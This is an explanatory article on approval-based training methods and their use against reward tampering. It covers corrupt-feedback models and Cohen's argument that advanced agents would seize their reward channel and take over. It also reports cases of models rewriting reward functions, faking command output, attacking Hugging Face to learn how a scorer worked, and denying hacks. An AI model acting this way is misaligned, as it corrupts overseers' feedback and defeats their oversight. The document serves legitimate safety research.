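# Approval-based methods for limiting agents' incentives to influence their own future reward

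## Rewards, overseers and the ways an agent can affect them

Approval-based methods train an artificial agent by having an overseer score each action on how good it looks, including its long-run consequences. An action gets no credit for later scores. The overseer may be a person, a group, or a model standing in for them. Researchers developed these methods to address a weakness in the usual approach, which rewards agents for results and lets them collect as much reward as they can over time. The programs, sensors and people that produce the reward are part of the world the agent acts in, and an agent that can influence them may gain more reward by doing so than by doing its job. The idea of directing agents by approval dates from 2014. Researchers at DeepMind later built two training methods on it, decoupled approval in 2020 and MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) in 2025.

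### An assistant and its ratings

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the everyday example of an automated personal assistant whose user gives it feedback, for instance by rating how satisfied they are. The assistant is the agent, and at each step it faces a state, which is the condition of the world at that moment, including the user's inbox and calendar as well as the user's mood and beliefs. It then takes an action, such as moving the cursor or typing text into an application. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward, here the user's rating.

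Training adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them with a mixture of reward signals. An update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

One rating on its own is seldom the point, since most useful work takes several steps. The return adds up the rewards from the present step onwards, usually counting later ones for less by means of a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

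return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the user's ratings over three steps are 3, 4 and 5. With γ = 1 the return is 12. With γ = 0.9 it is 3 + 3.6 + 4.05 = 10.65, and with γ = 0 it is 3. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so it can favor an action because of the rewards that follow later. The assistant may learn to ask a tedious question now, even though the user gives it a mediocre rating, because the answer lets it do better work later.

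### Intended and observed reward

Standard RL assumes that the agent receives the reward its designer intended, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption. This is reasonable in most simulators, where the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers the reward. It fails for the assistant because the user who supplies the ratings is part of the world the assistant acts on.

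*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to complete the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives from the reward process. For the assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the intended reward as the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation. The observed reward is whatever the user reports, which can differ from the intended reward when the user is in an odd frame of mind or has a one-sided picture of what the assistant did.

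A corruption function describes the gap between the true feedback and the feedback the agent observes. It takes the true feedback and the current state of the world as inputs and returns the observed feedback. Because the agent's actions change the state, they can also change the corruption. Training uses only the observed reward. The intended reward serves to evaluate the agent afterwards, and it may be impossible to compute outside a simulator.

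### The parts of a reward process

A reward process is everything that produces the observed reward. One part is the reward function, typically a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use such a bug to set its score directly. If the reward function is learned from human feedback, an agent could also tamper with the updates to it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update that installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

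The reward function also depends on its inputs, and false inputs can make it give the wrong reward even when its code is unchanged. In another of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it then stops driving.

The people who give feedback are the hardest part of the reward process to protect from the agent's influence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an assistant could get its user hooked on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so raise the ratings. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a traffic system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. This worry has some experimental support. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing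 LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models rewarded by simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when these were only 2% of users.

There is also a channel between the people and the agent, such as a rating form, a database or a network connection. Kumar and colleagues' simulator has a physical version of this channel, which stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

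### Tampering and gaming

Reward hacking means gaining high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues collected many examples of gaming. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The reward function worked as written in both cases, and a better one would have removed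 the problem. Leike and colleagues therefore regard gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model. They say that whether this works in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions, though they know of a few cases where researchers avoided gaming. Improving the reward model may not prevent tampering, which bypasses or changes the model.

The distinction between the two is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues count tampering with inputs as a kind of gaming, since the reward function is intact but receives misleading inputs. They also point out that a description of only states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered. That depends on which part of the world the designer regards as the reward function and on what the designer assumed the agent would leave alone.

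The distinction between gaming a reward measure and altering the reward process can be fine, since a single flattering reply could do both. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. If users already liked agreeable answers, the model was gaming a faulty measure. If an assistant's flattery makes users want more flattery, or makes them less able to notice bad answers, the assistant has altered the reward process.

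The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward tampering" more loosely, listing it among the closely related names for reward hacking in general. It also uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a model alters the tests, logs or observation channels through which oversight works. The narrow sense is more useful for understanding approval-based methods, which try to remove the gain from influencing later rewards and leave the quality of the reward function to other techniques.

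Hacks also differ in how many actions they need. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a hack single-step when one undesired action, such as a flattering reply, receives a high reward by itself. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to grant it access to the rating form and then, some steps later, edit the form.

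### Approval and myopic optimisation

An instantaneous reward measures how well things are going now, whereas approval is an overseer's score for how good an action is, including its expected long-run consequences. Suppose an assistant is booking a trip and asks for the user's passport number. The request gives the user no pleasure, so a rating of momentary satisfaction would be low. But a user who knows the booking requires the number would still approve of the request.

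*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval by comparison. If the overseer would rather the agent took action a than action b in a given state, a gets the higher score. The overseer only has to rank the actions correctly, which is easier than estimating how much reward each will eventually bring.

Since an approval score already covers the consequences, the training algorithm has no need to add later scores to it. It can use myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on the score for that action. In terms of the return this means setting γ to 0, so that the best policy is simply

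π(s) = the action a with the highest expected approval in state s.

Uesato and colleagues note that existing RL algorithms can do this without much change by treating approval as the reward and setting the discount factor to zero.

An agent that optimises myopically can still follow a long plan if it is trained on approval, provided the overseer recognises each step as good. With instantaneous ratings, its behaviour would be short-sighted, and the assistant would never learn to ask for the passport number. How well approval works depends on how much the overseer knows. For their theoretical results, Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer understands the environment well enough that maximising approval at each step also maximises the true return, which is a lot to assume for difficult tasks.

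Farquhar and colleagues write their training signal as an instantaneous reward plus an approval term, but they allow an overseer to give a single score that combines the two.

### Three sources of foresight

Doing useful work over many steps requires foresight, and methods for limiting an agent's tampering differ mainly in where that foresight comes from.

In ordinary RL, the optimiser is the part of the training algorithm that passes later rewards back to the actions that preceded them. Nobody has to understand why an action worked. This can produce strategies beyond human insight, such as Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go, however, has a perfectly specified reward. Where an agent can corrupt its reward, the optimiser passes back the corrupted rewards in the same way and credits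 the action that caused the corruption.

With approval, foresight comes instead from the overseer, who predicts where an action will lead without observing what it actually caused. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained myopically on such predictions has no reason to learn strategies the overseer cannot follow, because those strategies earn no extra approval. The agent will probably also miss good strategies that the overseer cannot follow. For example, it would have been difficult or impossible to find AlphaGo's Move 37 this way, given how the experts first judged it.

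The remaining source of foresight is the agent's own planning, and the agent may see further ahead than the overseer. In current-reward planning, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation, the agent forecasts the results of different actions and judges every forecast by its current reward function. If a forecast has the agent rewriting its reward function to always return the maximum, the rewrite adds nothing to the forecast's value, because the agent still judges it by the current function.

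### A three-action example

A small example with numbers makes it possible to compare the methods. An assistant acts twice. An overseer gives each action an approval score, and the feedback is the number that actually reaches the training algorithm. The two are equal unless the assistant has interfered. Its second action always scores 5. For its first action it has three options:

- Work: do the task. The score is 5.
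- Press: push a button that raises the feedback shown at once by 10. The score is 1.
- Prepare: arrange matters so that the feedback after the second step rises by 20. The score is 2.

| First action | Score for first action | Feedback after first step | Feedback after second step | Total feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Press | 1 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Prepare | 2 | 2 | 25 | 27 |

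Work has the highest score, and without interference it would also lead to the highest total (10, against 6 for Press and 7 for Prepare). Press brings the most immediate feedback. Prepare looks poor after the first step but brings the most feedback over both steps, because its entire gain comes with the feedback on a later action.

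## How the incentive to influence future reward arises

In the three-action example, ordinary RL favours Prepare because its total feedback is 27, compared with 16 for Press and 10 for Work. The agent therefore learns to prepare a later corruption of its feedback, although the overseer would rather it chose Work.

### How training arrives at Prepare

The agent can learn to choose Prepare without understanding where its reward comes from. Suppose it starts by choosing each first action a third of the time. Its average return is then (10 + 16 + 27) / 3, or about 17.7. Policy-gradient training, a common type of RL, typically compares each return with the average and makes an action more likely if its return was higher. Prepare is 9.3 above the average, while Press is 1.7 below it and Work is 7.7 below it, so the first updates shift probability towards Prepare. That raises the average, which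 puts Press and Work further below it, and the shift continues until the agent nearly always prepares.

The agent has to discover Prepare first. An agent that learns only by trial and error will settle on Press if it never tries Prepare, and will keep working if it tries neither. The fact that an agent has not corrupted its reward so far is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is absent. An agent that explores more widely, or that can predict the results of actions it has not tried, is more likely to find the corruption that increases its reward.

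Discounting changes the result less than one might expect. With a discount factor γ the returns are:

- Work: 5 + 5γ
- Press: 11 + 5γ
- Prepare: 2 + 25γ

Prepare returns more than Work once γ exceeds 0.15, and more than Press once γ exceeds 0.45. Below 0.45 the agent presses the button. It never chooses Work, because Press always returns 6 more. An agent that has to pursue distant results needs a γ close to 1, well above both thresholds.

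### Causal influence diagrams

With three actions and known numbers, comparing the totals is enough. The designer of a real system rarely has the numbers but may still know which variables can affect which others. A causal influence diagram represents that knowledge as a graph. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to work out which parts of a reward process an agent could benefit from influencing.

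In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, and diamonds represent utilities, the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. Circles represent everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. This requires that the agent can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the utility. If no path of arrows in the causal diagram leads from a decision through the variable to a utility node, the agent has no control incentive over that variable.

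The three-action example contains such a path:

first action → state of the feedback channel → feedback after the second step

Ordinary RL counts the second feedback towards the first action's return, so the path ends in a utility node. A designer could cut the path by securing the channel against the agent. Myopic optimisation leaves the channel exposed but does not count the second feedback towards the first action's return, so for that action the path no longer ends in a utility node.

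If every path from a variable to a utility runs through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Suppose an assistant reads a weather forecast before choosing a day for a picnic, and its reward depends on the actual weather. The forecast can affect the reward only by changing which day the assistant picks, so the assistant could gain by making the forecast more accurate but not by making it sunnier.

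### A reward function the agent can modify

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to an agent that can change its own reward function. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of RL, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. To this they add a variable Θₜ for the settings of the reward function at step t. The observed reward is then

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

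where Sₜ is the state. The intended reward uses the same state but the settings the designer had in mind, Θ*. The agent's first action, A₁, can now affect the next reward in two ways:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can earn reward by changing the world, as the designer hoped (the upper path), or by changing the settings that determine how the reward function scores the world (the lower path). People usually care about the state of the world and hardly at all about the settings, but ordinary RL gives the agent full credit for reward gained either way. The settings also carry over from one step to the next, so a single change can increase reward repeatedly.

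Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds. Two tiles hold the settings for rocks and diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and a setting flips when the agent stands on its tile. The observed reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area times the diamond setting, plus the number of rocks there times the rock setting. At the start, the settings wrongly favour rocks. A user occupies another tile, and when the agent visits it, the settings return to their intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

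An ordinary RL agent does best by setting the rewards for diamonds and rocks to +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 at each step, whereas the intended function would give 1 − 2 = −1. Visiting the user would reset the rock reward to −1, so the agent can also gain by avoiding the user. Everitt and colleagues count both stepping on the settings and walking around the user as tampering, because the designer assumed that the agent would do neither.

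### What a diagram can establish

A control incentive can exist only if there is a path, and it may be absent even then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The path through the settings is still there, but the agent cannot gain by changing them.

Even a real gain may be too small to change the agent's choice. If Prepare added only 2 to the later feedback instead of 20, its total would be 2 + 7 = 9, less than the 10 for Work. The agent would no longer have a reason to choose Prepare over Work, but the diagram would look the same. The size of the effect and the agent's ability to find and use it both matter, and the arrows don't show either.

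A finding of no incentive is only as reliable as the diagram, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that one thing cannot affect another. If a designer leaves out an arrow from the assistant's emails to the user's mood, the test may find no incentive even though the assistant can raise its ratings by flattering the user.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

A diagram leaves open how interference changes the feedback. The corrupt feedback MDP fills this in by building the corruption function into the standard model. In the version Uesato and colleagues use, each step goes as follows:

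1. In state Sₜ the agent takes an action and submits a query Kₜ, which asks the user for feedback on something.
2. The user's true feedback is D = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The agent observes c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, D), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on Sₜ₊₁, the state after the action takes effect, so Press can inflate its own score. In ordinary RL, the query is always the action the agent has just taken, and the observed feedback is the reward.

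If feedback can be corrupted in any way, no algorithm can reliably learn what the user wants. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others to this effect and give the simplest case, in which the corruption replaces all feedback with a constant and the agent learns nothing.

Feedback that looks informative can be just as useless. A second world could produce the same numbers as the three-action example without any corruption. There, the user truly rates Press at 11, and Prepare is legitimate groundwork that makes the next action worth 25. An agent receives identical feedback in both worlds, however long it trains. The best first action is Work in the corrupted world and Prepare in the other, so any algorithm that relies on the feedback alone must choose wrongly in at least one of them.

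A method that promises to avoid tampering therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume that it is additive and independent of the query:

c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ

Here cₛ is a fixed amount for each state s, added to the feedback whichever action the query is about. Press and Prepare both fit this description, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not. For example, if the assistant had talked the user into overrating one kind of action, the bonus would depend on the action.

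Under this assumption the return splits neatly into true scores and corruption:

| First action | True scores over both steps | Added by corruption | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Prepare | 7 | 20 | 27 |

Ordinary RL maximises the last column. When the possible corruption is large compared with the differences between true scores, as it is here, the corruption determines what the agent learns.

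### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably act on this incentive, because it can never rule out from its observations that the reward signal itself is the goal.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the reasoning by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent has to work out what determines its reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. Reward equals the number on the box in the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model, which puts the cause closer to the agent.

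The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. An agent that plans far ahead would keep gaining from further protection, since even a tiny risk to its reward is worth reducing. Cohen concludes that such an agent would take over the resources people need to live.

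The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen discusses objections to them in the interview and in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

One assumption is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Critics reply that training on reward need not produce an agent that thinks about reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a new video game 50 times and then moves on to another. It cannot do well unless it works out early what earns points in each game. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to model how they are scored, though an agent could do so without making the score its goal everywhere.

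Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth acquiring. One exception is a pessimistic agent, designed by Cohen, that avoids risks it does not understand. Another is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. Cohen expects few developers to build such agents by accident, and worries that quantilizers may not be capable enough to compete.

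The next assumption is that the agent has no strong initial bias against the proximal model. This looks doubtful for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a description of the computer that records the result. Cohen accepts this but thinks that an agent doing useful work in the world must understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

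The interviewer, Luca, suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those readings do not count. Cohen replied that the proximal model can still fit this training data, because reward could be whatever the camera records except while someone is pressing the "does not count" button. He left open whether many such exceptions could eventually make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to consider.

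The argument also requires that the agent can tell the two models apart with an experiment that sacrifices little reward. The main objection is that the agent may be myopic. If it cares only about its next few rewards, an experiment uses up much of the time in which it could benefit from the answer. An agent that has stopped learning cannot benefit at all. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave as the argument predicts, but expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods.

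Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably find some way to secure its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why it cannot. Physical containment could provide such a reason. Cohen has proposed sealing an agent and its human operator in together for each training episode and ending the episode if anyone opens the seal. He thinks this could work but does not expect it to become common because it would be a nuisance to set up.

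The last assumption is that a much more capable agent would beat people in the resulting contest if winning is possible. Fin, the interviewer, objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether other advanced agents might restrain such an agent. Cohen answered that the other agents would have the same incentive, so the first agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. This answer assumes that the other agents also maximise long-term reward, so it is weaker if they are designed differently.

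In the essay, Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent will violate at least one of the assumptions if nobody tries to avoid them, and calls even this figure optimistic. These are one researcher's judgements, and the assumptions about hypotheses and bias depend on how particular systems learn. The argument is most useful for understanding approval-based methods where it assumes that the agent loses little by experimenting, since a designer can shorten the agent's horizon.

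Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to less capable agents. An agent that cannot take over would expect people to shut it down once they noticed its tampering, so tampering would be a poor way to collect reward over the long run. In 2026, however, agents far too weak to take over tried extensively to tamper with their scoring.

### Evidence from language models

Early evidence came from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an experiment designed to look for tampering, in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of increasingly serious hacks. A small fraction of the time, the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not practised in training. By June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR was seeing related behaviour in ordinary capability tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that exploited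 bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

Much of what researchers now count as cheating is not tampering. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that exploit weak automated tests without altering them, by writing the expected answers directly into their programs, and agents that tamper with the tests themselves. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks where an agent could cheat without tampering, by skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data, or could tamper with the functions that evaluated its work. According to MIRI, Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes, which suggests that many were not accidents.

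UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an even broader definition of cheating in its evaluations. It covers any action that goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, whether or not it affects the scoring.

The most detailed case of attempted tampering comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

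The agents were supposed to obtain answers by breaking into a target program, but within hours they had found a way to derive the answers without doing so. Submitting such an answer would have been cheating without tampering. However, the agents wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers derived this way, so they began looking for ways to change what the scorer would see or how it would grade. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, and others worked on altering logs or interfering with grading.

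The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn enough about the scorer to trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to their tasks, or for credentials and shared infrastructure.

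Their success was limited. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' sample contained faked command output, but the fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. Agents also edited some logs, though the investigators found no case of agents changing the original source of the transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

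The agents' behaviour resembles Prepare in one respect, because breaking into another company's systems brought no immediate reward and could benefit them only through a later score. It fits less well with the idea that each agent was maximising its own score, since some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Some of these agents expected the scorer to reject them anyway and so had less to lose, but the information still mainly helped others. The runs were also evaluations, and their scores may never have influenced training. The incident is good evidence that agents will try to influence how they are scored, but it does not establish that training taught them to do so by crediting earlier actions with later rewards.

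The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, outside the period that METR and Greenblatt examined. OpenAI reported at the Black Hat security conference that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on a computer cluster running Artifactory, the internal software repository they had been using to exchange messages. Having this access is not tampering, but an agent using it to alter the settings of its own evaluation would be. Reading private grading code would not change anything directly, but it could help an agent tamper or cheat later.

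Measuring how often current models cheat requires broader tests. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December that includes a test of reward hacking. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates at the high end, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

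These rates cover every way of exploiting an objective or its evaluation without completing the task, not just tampering, so a model could reach 62.8% entirely through shortcuts that leave the scoring untouched. Gray Swan attributes much reward hacking to training, where a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. This can happen through a single well-rewarded action as easily as through a long plan. The rates do not distinguish between the two, so they do not show how much cheating would disappear if training stopped crediting actions with later rewards.

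## Training on approval of actions instead of reward for outcomes

An ordinary RL agent learns to choose Prepare because that action leads to a higher score later. An agent that picks each action by how good an overseer would consider it doesn't use the later score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such agents in December 2014 in the essay *Approval directed agents*, which is also on the website Arbital.

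### Christiano's proposal

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't have to give the actual rating, so he can oversee many agents, and Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought even when Arthur has to decide in a second.

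In the three-action example, Arthur would predict ratings of 5 for Work, 1 for Press and 2 for Prepare, so Arthur would choose Work. Pressing the button changes the number that reaches a training algorithm, but not what Hugh would think of pressing it.

Christiano argues that actions are much easier to judge than outcomes, because judging an outcome might require evaluating a future that spans billions of years. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), he gives the example of an agent, Arthur, choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Arthur's overseer, Hugh, only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what Arthur knows, not where it actually is. Arthur can do no better than follow that judgement.

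The size of the ratings matters when Arthur is unsure what Hugh knows. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of about −0.01 and Arthur takes the detour.

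### Why the agent need not defend its goals or ratings

An agent with a long-term goal usually has a reason to keep that goal, since a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the original one. For similar reasons, it may resist being switched off or try to keep its future ratings high. By contrast, Arthur, an approval-directed agent, chooses based only on how Hugh, his overseer, would rate today's options. Locking Hugh out of the rating system might improve tomorrow's ratings, but they don't affect today's choice, so Arthur would do it only if Hugh would approve.

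Likewise, Arthur shuts down when told to if Hugh would approve of that, even if Arthur believes it could be more useful by staying on. Arthur may still guard its rating system against hackers, or preserve the way it makes decisions, but only where Hugh would want that.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who might correct it. An exception is if the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, which might approve of deceiving Hugh to keep its influence.

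The argument is weaker when Arthur has to learn what approval means from examples. In one version of the proposal, Hugh can enter a rating for any past action, and a clever Arthur eventually realises that "approval" means whatever rating someone enters. Christiano expects Arthur to predict these ratings without trying to manipulate them. But he points out that someone else could enter false ratings, and that Arthur might act on them as soon as it expected them.

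### Helping an overseer judge a more capable agent

Arthur acts only on what it expects Hugh to like, so its decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make. Christiano's first remedy is to imagine a Hugh with more time, powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also judge smaller steps, for instance by rating how a chess program explores possible moves instead of the move it finally plays. If Hugh can judge billions of small steps well, the whole system may play far better than he does.

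The other remedy is to improve the overseer and the agent together. A simple Arthur helps Hugh evaluate a slightly more capable successor, which then helps him evaluate the next one. Christiano and Amodei later described a related method, iterated amplification, in *Amplifying AI training*. It aims to train AI on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, doubts that amplification would work well but thinks approval-directed agents may be worth saving. An agent inventing new nanotechnology would consider plans in terms its overseer has never heard of, and a learned imitation of that overseer would understand them no better. The imitation would also have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to check, and its judgments might drift away from the real overseer's. Byrnes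 offers no solution to either problem. More time to think helps the overseer only if he can understand the plan at all, so Christiano's proposal depends heavily on the overseer's assistants.

### TAMER and COACH

Researchers had already trained agents on people's judgements of individual actions, but to make teaching easier rather than to prevent tampering. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches an agent and presses one key for praise and another for criticism. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*). It ignores future feedback and relies on the trainer to consider long-term effects.

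Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game, while the earlier methods in the comparison cleared at most five. But one of those methods, a genetic algorithm, cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further. Human judgement helped the agent learn quickly but limited how well it eventually played, much as Christiano's argument about the weaker partner implies.

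TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, and then acceptably in the third. The first step of the third round was the same in each case, but on a scale from −50 to 50, people gave it an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

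MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the expected return from following the current policy throughout. In the three-action example, the true totals are 10 for Work, 6 for Press and 7 for Prepare. Prepare has an advantage of +1 and deserves mild praise if the assistant always presses, but its advantage falls to −3 once the assistant always works.

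The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

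COACH is not always myopic. People react late and often give no feedback, so its real-time version keeps a fading record of recent actions and applies each new piece of feedback to all of them. If the record fades by a factor λ at each step, an action is also credited with λ times the feedback on the next action, as it would be with a discount factor of λ. Prepare would then do better than Press once λ exceeded 0.45, as in ordinary RL. A designer who wants protection against tampering therefore has to keep the record short.

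Myopia also has drawbacks for teaching. Knox and Stone (2014) later developed a version of TAMER that takes future human feedback into account, and found that this helped agents understand the task at a higher level. Taking future feedback into account would also give an agent a reason to influence it.

### Approval-optimal policies

Uesato and colleagues call a policy approval-optimal if, in every state, it maximizes the expected value of δ(s, a), the overseer's true approval of action a in state s. They assume that such a policy also maximizes long-run return. This assumption holds in the three-action example, where Work has both the highest approval and the highest long-run return.

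Even an overseer who understands the task can misjudge an action, because its value depends on what the agent does next. For example, booking a tight flight connection is a good choice only if the assistant will reliably notice delays. An overseer who scores each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards may therefore train an error-prone agent to start plans it can't finish.

Uesato and colleagues think the overseer should ideally take the agent's actual behaviour into account, but suspect that people might find this unnatural. The dog experiment gives some reason for optimism because people adjusted their scores to the dog's past behaviour without being told to, but it doesn't show that they can predict the mistakes of a complicated agent.

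### What myopia removes and what it leaves

Suppose an assistant trains myopically on approval and receives the overseer's score for each action after taking it. This is coupled approval, because the action being scored can also corrupt the score. The observed scores for the first action are 11 for Press, 5 for Work and 2 for Prepare.

If the assistant starts by choosing each action a third of the time, its average score is 6. Prepare scores 4 below the average and Work scores 1 below, so training makes both less likely, whereas ordinary RL made Prepare more likely. Press scores 5 above the average, so the assistant learns to press the button. Myopic training no longer rewards the assistant for arranging a later corruption, but it still rewards causing one immediately.

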